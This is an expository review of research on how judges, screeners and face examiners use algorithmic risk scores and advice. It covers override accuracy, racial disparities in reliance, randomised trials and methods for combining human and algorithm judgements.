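*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict that outcome, which they call "crime" for short. Their algorithm combined many decision trees and was much more complex than the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

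Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. This alone doesn't prove that the judges forecast badly, because they might have known the risk and accepted it.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges to test whether judges rank defendants correctly by risk. If they did, and differed only in how much risk they tolerated, a strict judge would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, plus the riskiest of the rest. The researchers divided judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed more people than the most lenient group. All of these extra detentions could have come from the 12% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only a third did.

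The stricter judges' jailing rate was 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient group's, and they reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by raising the rate 6.3 points. This comparison largely avoids the selective labels problem because it only involves jailing people whom lenient judges had released, so their outcomes are known.

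The best-known results come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm made every release decision. It could cut missed court dates by about 25% at the judges' existing jailing rate, or jail about 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. These figures are less certain because the researchers had to estimate how people whom judges had jailed would have behaved if released, using released defendants with similar records, as in the example above. The researchers report broadly similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges knew.

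According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges' mistakes depended on how serious the current charge was. Judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the charge was minor, and they often treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious. The current charge is the most vivid fact in the case, but a long record of missed court dates may better predict whether a defendant will miss another.

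Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. This model keeps a judge's usual habits but leaves out whatever is peculiar to a case, including private information and noise. The model did better than the judges by a wide margin, so noise more than cancelled out any benefit the judges got from private information.

Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that he estimated at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing the judges' decisions where they made such mistakes was an improvement, but whether replacing all their decisions was better depended on how one weighed jailing against misconduct.

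### The judges who beat the tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who had a risk tool and could override it, whereas the New York study compared judges with an algorithm that would replace them. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020.

Before each hearing, the judge got a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. The report also contained information that the tool did not use, such as a description of the charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore see most of the information that judges had beyond the tool's inputs, which is rare in this kind of study.

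The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. An override might mean only that the judge was more lenient or stricter than the tool, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again. If a judge differed from the tool only in leniency, the defendants the judge released would have the same rate of misconduct as those with the lowest scores.

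On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The successful judges overrode risk scores about as often as the others, and for people with similar records, so a target for the override rate, such as the 10% in the guide to COMPAS, wouldn't distinguish good judgement from bad. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

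The judges who overruled risk scores successfully differed from the others in their use of private information. Angelova and colleagues repeated the test with a model that predicted the judges' own decisions. The successful judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the information it lacked was helping them. The other judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as the New York judges had.

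The less successful judges misread several signals:

- They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.
- They gave too little weight to the aggravating factors noted in the report, such as a threat to a victim or witness, which were good predictors.
- After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other defendants, including low-risk ones. This did not detectably reduce misconduct.

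The less successful judges set money bail more often. A judge who sets bail must also predict whether the defendant can pay, and a mistake can jail a low-risk person or free a high-risk one. The successful judges more often ordered counselling or addiction treatment. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

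Angelova and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of the judges beat the tool, but they warn that their estimates are too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. A court therefore could not rely on these estimates to give discretion only to the judges who use it well. The findings also come from very short hearings. A judge who questions defendants at length might gain more private information, or more noise.

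### Virginia judges with other aims

Following a score more closely makes sense only if the judge and the tool have the same aim. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges can consider punishment and culpability as well as the risk of reoffending. Most of the figures here come from an earlier version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019).

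Virginia introduced a risk tool statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. The state wanted to keep the least risky quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. Judges were advised to give defendants who scored below a cutoff a lighter punishment, such as probation, but could ignore the advice.

Judges gave a lighter punishment to fewer than half of the defendants whom the tool recommended for one. Still, defendants just below the cutoff for that recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. People on either side of the cutoff pose almost the same risk, so the recommendation probably caused the difference.

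Sentences became shorter for low-risk defendants and longer for high-risk ones, and the overall incarceration rate stayed about the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the tool had helped judges jail the people most likely to reoffend.

Age is a large part of the explanation. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The table compares defendants under 23 with older ones after the tool's introduction.

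| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

By overruling the tool, judges spared young defendants most of the extra punishment they would have received if judges had followed its scores. A researcher who counted only reoffending would call many of these overrides mistakes. A judge might reply that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who committed the same theft, and that the score has no bearing on blame.

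That defence doesn't apply to every departure. Judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring White defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Statewide, the tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities, though the estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool seemed to influence judges most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than White defendants with the same scores.

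Judges also appeared to use the tool less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that they did not find it useful. Even a model the researchers built explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, so the judges may have been right to expect little from the tool. However, most cases ended in guilty pleas, and prosecutors had the scores while they negotiated, so some of the decisions attributed to judges were partly made by prosecutors.

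The state introduced a separate tool for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, but average sentences fell. Judges told the researchers that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who wouldn't have. Low scores may have protected them from criticism and let them be as lenient as they had previously not dared to be.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions too, so studies such as the one in New York may have counted deliberate leniency as bad forecasting. This could shrink the simulated gains, but it doesn't easily explain why a model of the judges outperformed the judges themselves. A model that predicts judges' decisions from defendants' records should reproduce any consistent leniency towards the young. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results when they analysed age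 groups separately.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Unlike these studies, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether the judge received a risk score in each case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges' decisions. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit.

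The judge could release a defendant on a signed promise to return to court or require a cash deposit. The judge also always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job and family. The analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

The table is based on counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which analyses a slightly updated version of the data.

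| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the PSA changed who got cash bail more than it changed the number of people who got it. It also reduced disagreements with the tool by about a fifth, from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%. The online volunteers studied by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues moved towards their tool by almost the same proportion.

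Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In the counts above, 70% is how often the judge agreed with the PSA without seeing it. The advice therefore did not cause most of the agreement.

The researchers can also use the random assignment to compare accuracy, even though nobody knows what people given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. About the same share of defendants in each group should be people who would have committed no new crime if released this way. If the judge releases more of these people on a signature in one group, the judge must have given fewer of them needless cash bail there. The researchers can count these releases, so they can work out the difference in needless cash bail between the groups.

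In the earlier version of the data, the judge released 705 people on a signature in each group. Of these, 211 committed a new crime in the group without the PSA, and 202 did in the group with it. Adjusted for the slightly different group sizes, these counts imply that the PSA reduced the judge's errors by just under 2 percentage points. The same calculation for new violent crime gives an increase of about 2 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change for missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime.

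The researchers call their estimates relatively precise, but the trial could still have missed a useful gain. A rough calculation from the raw counts for new crime gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. On balance, the PSA moved only about 6% of decisions towards its recommendation, so even if every one of those changes had been right, the gain might not have shown up clearly. The same judge decided the cases with and without the PSA, and may have learned from the printouts how it weighs a record, which would make the two groups more alike.

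The evidence was clearer that the PSA alone did worse than the judge, unlike the algorithms in most of the face matching experiments. Following its recommendation every time would have produced many more needless decisions to require cash bail than the judge made, with or without advice, and more errors overall about new violent crime. Overriding the PSA therefore did not make decisions less accurate, and a rule requiring judges to follow it would have made them worse.

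How much worse the tool's decisions were than the judge's depends on how harmful each type of error is. For violent crime, the judge did better even if failing to prevent one crime was counted as nearly three times as bad as needlessly requiring cash bail. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if needless cash bail was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 1:100 to 100:1. Like the tool, Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was harsher and less accurate than the judge.

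But the result doesn't show that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. If about 5% of defendants would commit a violent crime, a rule that requires cash bail from 36% must be wrong about at least 31 people in every 100, however well it ranks them. A judge who requires it from 25% could be wrong about as few as 20. The county could reduce the PSA's disadvantage by setting it to recommend cash bail less often.

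Differences in method help explain why the tool in Wisconsin did worse than judges, while the one in the mid-Atlantic city did better than most of them. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges and the tool at the same release rate, which tests how well each ranks defendants by risk. In Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the judge received them, so their results also depend on where the cutoff was set. The two studies also involved different tools and judges.

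### Screeners who caught a faulty score

The strongest case for letting people override an algorithm comes from outside the courts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, software gave them a score from 1 to 20 that summarised hundreds of facts about the family from public records. If the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the software labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

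The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some scores. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a score might leave out, for example, a parent's past contact with the child welfare system. The researchers calculated the correct scores and checked whether workers had noticed that anything was wrong.

Workers often seem to have recognised families who needed help even when the displayed score was too low. When that score was between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, but to only about 30% of the others. Of the families they visited, the investigators opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

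Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the software labelled mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those that got the label only because of the fault. Some of the investigations in this second group may have been reasonable on other grounds, such as what the caller had said.

The workers also took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more of the cases with high scores. They investigated 71% of the reports that should have had the mandatory label, up from 58% before.

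De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still look up the original records, which showed the missing history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers trained to rely on the score from their first day might not catch the same mistakes. The researchers could not test either explanation because they studied decisions that had already been made.

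The workers succeeded because the software had the wrong facts and they could see the right ones. Checking the records would not have revealed the errors a score makes even when all its inputs are correct. The study is therefore a good argument for letting staff correct faulty data, but weaker support for letting them override a correctly calculated score on a hunch.

### Whether courts rely too much on scores

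Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest that judges rely too much on risk scores. They cite the frequent overrides, the lack of a detectable effect in Wisconsin and the declining influence of the Virginia tool. There is little sign that judges let a score replace their own thinking, which many lawyers had feared.

However, a judge who rejects half of a tool's recommendations could still over-rely on it by accepting some that should have been rejected. To measure over-reliance, a researcher would need to know what the judge would have decided without the advice and what the defendant would have done if released. None of these studies can establish both for an individual case.

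Recommendations can also have a large effect on close decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, yet the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation and found that a recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

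Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge may face for a decision. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice may have to answer for it if the person commits a crime, while a judge who followed the advice can point to the tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, similarly found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct before trial hardly changed.

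These judges may have followed the tool to protect themselves. Automation bias probably doesn't explain their behaviour, because an election gives nobody a reason to think that a score has become more accurate. Training judges to question scores would do little to stop them from following scores for self-protection, because a judge can doubt a recommendation and still find it safer to follow.

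## Whether reliance on advice differs by race

In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient with a White defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same high risk score. This disparity could have arisen even if the scores had been equally accurate for both groups.

Race can affect an advised decision in three ways. First, the algorithm's errors may differ by race. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as White ones. Second, the person's own accuracy may differ by race, as in the own-race effect. Third, the person may follow the same advice more readily for one race than for another. An agency can find the first problem by testing its software, and the second by testing its staff without the software. Neither test would detect the third, which arises only when staff use the software.

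### Identical scores and different overrides

Suppose a court has two groups of 100 defendants with the same distribution of scores. In each group, the tool recommends jail for 40 people, of whom 20 would reoffend if released, and release for 60, of whom 10 would reoffend. The judge overrides the tool differently in the two groups, and the overrides are unrelated to who would reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
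|---|---|---|
| Jailed against a recommendation to release | 6 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Released against a recommendation to jail | 20 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Total overrides | 26 | 26 |
| Total jailed | 26 | 38 |
| Jailed, among the 70 who would not have reoffended | 15 | 23 |

The tool treats the groups identically, but the judge jails almost 50% more people in group B. A court would miss this disparity if it audited only the tool or counted only total overrides, which number 26 in each group. To find it, the court would have to count overrides towards jail and overrides towards release separately.

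Different override rates can be fair. If the police arrest people of one race more readily than others for the same conduct, that group's records overstate its risk, and a judge who discounts its high scores may be correcting an error. The judge may also have information that the algorithm lacks. The selective labels problem makes it hard to tell these cases from bias.

### Disparate interactions

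Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, looked for racial differences in reliance on advice in an experiment with 554 American online workers, about 80% of whom were White. Each worker read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of missing court or being arrested before trial. One group saw only the profiles, and the other also saw a risk score. The tool that produced the score did not use race, but the profiles stated it because a judge would also know it.

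Both groups judged defendants from the same pool of 500, so the researchers could measure how far the score moved the average estimate for each defendant:

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

Here *r* is the score, *c* is the average estimate of people who did not see it, and *t* is the average estimate of people who did. If the average estimate is 30% without the score and 36% with it, and the score is 40%, the score's influence is 0.6.

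| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of scores above the unaided estimate | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Estimates higher than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Estimates equal to the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Estimates lower than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Scores lower than the unaided estimate had an influence of about 0.6 for both races, while higher scores had more influence for Black defendants than for White ones. Green and Chen call such patterns "disparate interactions", meaning that people's use of the tool raises estimates for Black defendants and lowers them for White defendants.

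The racial difference in influence looks larger than it is because the influence measure divides by the distance between the score and the unaided estimate, which magnifies small gaps when that distance is short. When the score was above the unaided estimate, the distance averaged only 11 percentage points, and the score raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White ones. The 1.2-point gap was not quite statistically significant, but it was significant when the researchers analysed each prediction separately. The racial difference appeared only where the distance was about 10 points.

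The advice also helped about as much with Black defendants as with White ones. It closed 59% of the gap in average score between unaided people and the tool for Black defendants, and 60% for White defendants. People who saw the advice still had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants (18.3%) than for White ones (9.0%). But so did the tool and the unaided group, so most of that difference may not come from how people used the advice.

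Participants also seem to have reacted to defendants' records more than to race itself. They tended to go above the score when a defendant was young, faced a violent charge, had missed court before or had many past arrests and convictions. Once the researchers took these facts into account, race was not significantly related to departures from the score. The tool had already used the same facts, so participants were counting them twice. Black defendants had longer records on average, so double counting raised their estimates more. But race remained significant in the separate analysis of how much the higher scores influenced participants.

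An experiment could separate the effect of race from that of criminal record by giving everybody the same profile and score and changing only the stated race. Green and Chen used real defendants, whose race and records are correlated.

How such habits affect racial disparity depends on which facts people react to. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than White ones. The online workers raised their risk estimates for young defendants, which would raise estimates for Black defendants, but the Virginia judges overrode scores to spare young defendants, which on its own would have helped Black defendants. So online workers are a poor guide to the size, or even the direction, of this indirect effect among judges.

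A judge who is supposed to correct a biased tool would need to notice the bias, but participants also could not tell whether the tool was fair. Each saw a different sample of defendants, and the gap between the tool's false positive rates for the two races varied from sample to sample. Participants' ratings of the tool's fairness had no significant relationship with the size of this gap.

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, raise another possibility, that a score makes people care more about risk and less about other aims. This can widen a racial gap even if people with equal scores are treated equally. Suppose 20 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another have high scores. A judge who jails 40% of high scorers and 20% of the rest jails 24 people in the first group and 28 in the second.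 If the tool makes the judge focus on risk, and the rates change to 60% and 10%, the judge jails 20 and 30, so the gap grows from 4 people to 10.

### Judges in Kentucky

Albright studied a change in Kentucky's bail system. The state already calculated a risk score from twelve questions. For example, a pending case added 7 points and lacking a settled local address added 2, according to McKay's article *Who decides?* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2025). Judges saw only whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

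In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for people in the low and moderate groups. About 90% of cases fell into these groups, but in the months before the law, judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail. The score was still calculated the same way, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, but they had apparently already done so in about 80% of cases, so the recommendation caused most of the rise. The clearest evidence of its effect comes from people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Their low risk was obvious without a score, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

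*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), an earlier paper by the same economist, found that the gap between Black and White defendants in release without money bail grew after the law, for two reasons. Judges in counties with a larger White population changed their decisions more, so White defendants benefited more often. The same judge was also more likely to override the recommendation for a Black defendant at moderate risk than for a similar White defendant.

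Only the second reason involves a judge relying on advice differently depending on the defendant's race. The first could produce a statewide gap even if every judge treated Black and White defendants the same. This may help explain why Megan Stevenson, who studied the same law, found no effect on racial disparities after allowing for different trends between regions.

The overrides are stronger evidence than the online experiment because the judges were making real decisions. But they do not prove that race caused the difference, since the judges may have had information that was not in the data. Fear of blame could also explain the difference. If a judge expects more criticism for releasing a Black defendant who goes on to commit a crime, following the recommendation gives the judge less protection from blame.

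Defendants' wealth may also matter. Albright cites an experiment by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues (2019) in which judges read about a hypothetical defendant. The same risk information made them less likely to jail a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to jail a relatively poor one.

### Selective adherence

People may accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), they report three experiments in the Netherlands about a school that had to decide which teacher's contract not to renew.

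In the first experiment, 605 participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. The second, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority than the same prediction about a teacher from the majority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert again made no significant difference, so selective adherence does not seem to be unique to algorithms.

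The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them from immigrant backgrounds. The scandal may have made civil servants more careful about such advice. They may also differ from the public in other ways, or the earlier result may have been due to chance. One positive result and one failed replication are weak grounds for expecting selective adherence from officials in general.

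### When to lean more on advice about a face

In face matching, some difference in reliance by race would be sensible. Under the formula for joint accuracy, people who are less accurate without advice gain more from following an algorithm of a given accuracy. A reviewer who is less accurate on other-race faces should therefore rely more on good advice about those faces.

That changes if the algorithm is also less accurate on those faces. Kokje and colleagues used a real algorithm to judge about 100 pairs of White men's faces and 100 pairs of Arab men's faces. It made 3 errors on the White faces (about 97% accuracy) and 11 on the Arab faces (about 89%).

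Suppose a White reviewer, without advice, correctly judges 90% of pairs of White faces and 85% of pairs of Arab faces. The last column of the table assumes independent errors.

| Faces | Reviewer alone | Algorithm alone | Disagreements in which the algorithm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 97% | 78% |
| Arab, with an equally good algorithm | 85% | 97% | 85% |
| Arab, with the weaker algorithm | 85% | 89% | 59% |

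If an algorithm is equally accurate on White and Arab faces and the reviewer adopts half of its advice, joint accuracy is 93.5% on White faces and 91% on Arab faces. The reviewer can close this gap by adopting 71% of the advice on Arab faces. The algorithm is 12 points more accurate than the reviewer on those faces, so adopting 71% of its advice raises accuracy by about 8.5 points, from 85% to 93.5%.

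With the weaker algorithm, a reviewer who adopts half of the advice on Arab faces reaches 87% accuracy, and one who adopts all of it reaches only 89%. To reach 93.5%, the reviewer would have to tell good advice from bad. The algorithm is still more accurate than the reviewer on Arab faces. The reviewer needs more help with these faces than with White ones, but the algorithm's advice on them deserves less trust.

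A reviewer cannot easily tell which of these situations applies. The algorithm's overall accuracy of 93% does not show the difference between the two sets of faces. Agencies would have to tell reviewers the error rates for each group at the threshold the agency uses.

### Race in the experiments on faces

An experiment testing whether people rely more on advice about other-race faces has to vary the race of the viewer, the race of the face and whether the advice is right. Several experiments vary some of these factors.

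The study by Howard and colleagues comes closest to testing whether reliance on advice differs by race. Of the volunteers who saw labels, 97 were Black and 80 were White. Because of the own-race effect, the researchers added pairs of African American faces to a set from a standard British test. Every pair had a correct label for some volunteers and an incorrect one for others. They report that the labels had a consistent effect on volunteers of different races.

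This does not settle the question, because an average over all faces can hide the effect. Suppose a "same" label raised White volunteers' ratings by 0.3 points for White faces and 0.5 for Black faces, and raised Black volunteers' ratings by 0.5 for White faces and 0.3 for Black faces. Both groups would rely more on the labels for other-race faces, yet each group's average increase would be 0.4. The article gives no results by race of face, and with only 12 pairs, a breakdown would depend heavily on a few photographs. Howard and colleagues call for larger and more diverse sets of faces to study how race affects people who work with algorithms.

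Mueller and colleagues chose faces to reflect London's population, so 54% were White, 21% Asian, 14% Black and 11% of mixed or other ethnicity. Fewer than half of the participants described themselves as White. Participants answered first without advice and then with it, so the data could show whether people reject correct advice more often for other-race faces, but the article does not report this. The data could not show whether people accept wrong advice more often for these faces, because the algorithm made no errors. The White faces were those of Polish media personalities, while the others came from modelling agencies, so any difference in results between White and other faces could reflect the type of photograph as well as race.

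*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used the same White and Arab faces as the earlier German experiments, with advice that was right for 92.5% of the pairs. But 232 of the 243 participants were White, so the experiments could not separate the effect of the viewer's race from the difficulty of the faces. The article also reports the results for both sets of faces together. In one experiment, participants could choose whether to see the advice, so separate results might at least show whether they asked for it more often for Arab faces.

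Combining the two sets causes another problem in the earlier experiments by Kokje and colleagues. About 79% of the pairs with wrong advice showed Arab faces, compared with just under half of the pairs with right advice. Most participants were White and may have found Arab faces harder to match whatever the advice, so the drop in accuracy on pairs with wrong advice may overstate the harm that advice did. Others could check this by using the public data to compare each pair's results with and without advice.

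The 801 reviewers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues included 349 Black and 250 White people, enough for a useful comparison of the two groups, but the article does not compare reviewers by race. Doing so could show whether Black and White reviewers catch different false matches, but not whether they rely differently on advice, because the reviewers never saw the algorithm's answers.

Stewart and Kukucka's experiment cannot answer the question either, because each task used faces of only one race. None of these studies reports how reliance varies with the combination of the viewer's race, the face's race and whether the advice was correct. It is therefore still unknown whether the own-race effect makes people rely more on an algorithm.

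### An experiment that could answer it

Researchers could recruit 200 Black and 200 White viewers and show each viewer 40 pairs of Black faces and 40 pairs of White faces. Half the pairs in each set would show the same person. The researchers would take all the photographs from the same kind of source and choose pairs so that Black viewers found the Black faces about as hard to judge as White viewers found the White ones.

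For each pair of faces, viewers would give an answer, see advice and then give a final answer. The advice would be wrong for 10 of the 40 pairs in each set. The researchers would rotate the errors so that every pair came with correct advice for some viewers and wrong advice for others. Otherwise, the wrong advice might fall on the hardest pairs.

If viewers' first answers were right about 75% of the time, each viewer would have seven or eight chances per set to abandon a right answer for wrong advice, and about as many to correct a wrong answer. Together, the 400 viewers would have about 3,000 chances of each kind for own-race faces and as many for other-race faces. By a simple calculation, detecting a rise in the adoption of wrong advice from 40% to 50% would take about 385 chances in each condition. The real requirement is higher because answers from the same viewer, or about the same pair,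 are not independent.

The main comparison would be between own-race and other-race faces. If viewers adopted both right and wrong advice more often for other-race faces, they would be trusting the algorithm more where they were less able to judge for themselves. If they adopted only wrong advice more often, they would be worse at recognising the algorithm's mistakes, and telling them to trust it either more or less would not solve the problem. If both groups of viewers relied more on advice about Black faces, the cause would be something about those faces or people's beliefs about them rather than the own-race effect.

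A second version could make the algorithm 90% accurate on faces of one race and 60% accurate on faces of the other, without telling viewers. This would show whether viewers notice that the advice is less accurate for one group, or keep following it because they find those faces hard to judge.

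## Combining separate judgements and choosing when to show advice

People who take an algorithm's advice have to decide which of its answers to trust, and most people do this badly. An agency can spare them this decision through independent combination, in which the person and the algorithm judge each case separately and a fixed rule, such as averaging, combines their answers. The person never sees the algorithm's answer, so it cannot anchor their own judgement.

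The drawback is that nobody makes the final decision in the usual sense. An officer may disagree with an average that includes their own rating, and a judge would struggle to give reasons for a ruling produced by a formula.

### Putting two judgements on one scale

If two judges can answer only "same" or "different", a fixed rule has nothing to go on when they disagree, because neither side has a majority. Ratings solve this problem, since they also record how sure each judge is. The people whose data Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) use in *Unlocking the power of partnership* rated pairs of faces from 1 (sure they are the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people). The algorithm produced a distance between the two faces' templates, and a larger distance meant less similar faces. To put the distances on the people's scale, the researchers used this formula:

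rescaled score = (*s* − *s*_min) / (*s*_max − *s*_min) × (*h*_max − *h*_min) + *h*_min

Here *s* is the distance for one pair, *s*_min and *s*_max are the smallest and largest distances in the test, and *h*_min and *h*_max are the lowest and highest ratings people gave. The combined answer is the average of the rescaled score and the person's rating.

In an invented test, the distances run from 20 to 120 and the ratings from 1 to 5.

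| Pair | Truth | Person's rating | Algorithm's distance | Rescaled score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same | 1 | 80 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| B | Same | 4 | 20 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| C | Different | 5 | 70 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| D | Different | 3 | 120 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The person wrongly rates B as less alike than D, and the algorithm wrongly scores A as less alike than C. Each correctly ranks three of the four combinations of a "same" pair and a "different" pair, so each has an AUC of 0.75. Their average ranks all four correctly because each was clearly right where the other was wrong. If both had ranked B and D the wrong way round, the average would have too.

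The rescaling depends heavily on the two most extreme pairs. If the test also included an unusual pair with a distance of 420, the four scores in the table would all fall between 1 and 2, and the average would depend mostly on the person's judgement. A passport gate handles one traveller at a time, so an agency would have to set the range in advance.

### How accurate the weaker partner must be

Suppose two judges' ratings contain equal amounts of random error, and the errors are unrelated. When a rule adds the ratings together, the useful information adds up in full, but the errors partly cancel, so their spread grows only by a factor of √2. The sensitivity of the average is therefore

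*d′* of the average = (*d′*₁ + *d′*₂) / √2

If two judges each have a *d′* of 1.5, averaging their judgements gives a *d′* of 2.12. But if one has 1.5 and the other 0.5, the average has a *d′* of 1.41, which is worse than the better judge alone. The average beats the better judge only if the weaker judge's *d′* is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better judge's.

The requirement is higher when the two judges tend to make the same errors. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the divisor becomes √(2(1 + ρ)). With a correlation of 0.5, the weaker judge needs 73% of the better one's *d′*, and two judges who each have a *d′* of 1.5 reach only 1.73 together.

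An agency that knew how accurate each judge was could give the better one more weight. With the best weights, the pair would reach the *d′* given earlier for an ideal pair, √(*d′*₁² + *d′*₂²), which is never below the better judge's own. Judges with *d′* of 1.5 and 0.5 would reach 1.58. An agency can take a simple average without knowing each judge's accuracy, but if one judge is weak, the average can be less accurate than the better judge alone.

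### Tests with face examiners

In an early test of such combinations for face matching, Phillips, Yates and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of faces (*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, 2018). The participants included examiners who write reports for courts, reviewers who make quicker decisions about matters such as visas, and "super-recognisers", who have a natural gift for identifying faces (UNSW, *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*, 2018). All three groups were more accurate than the fingerprint examiners and students who also took the test, though individuals varied widely.

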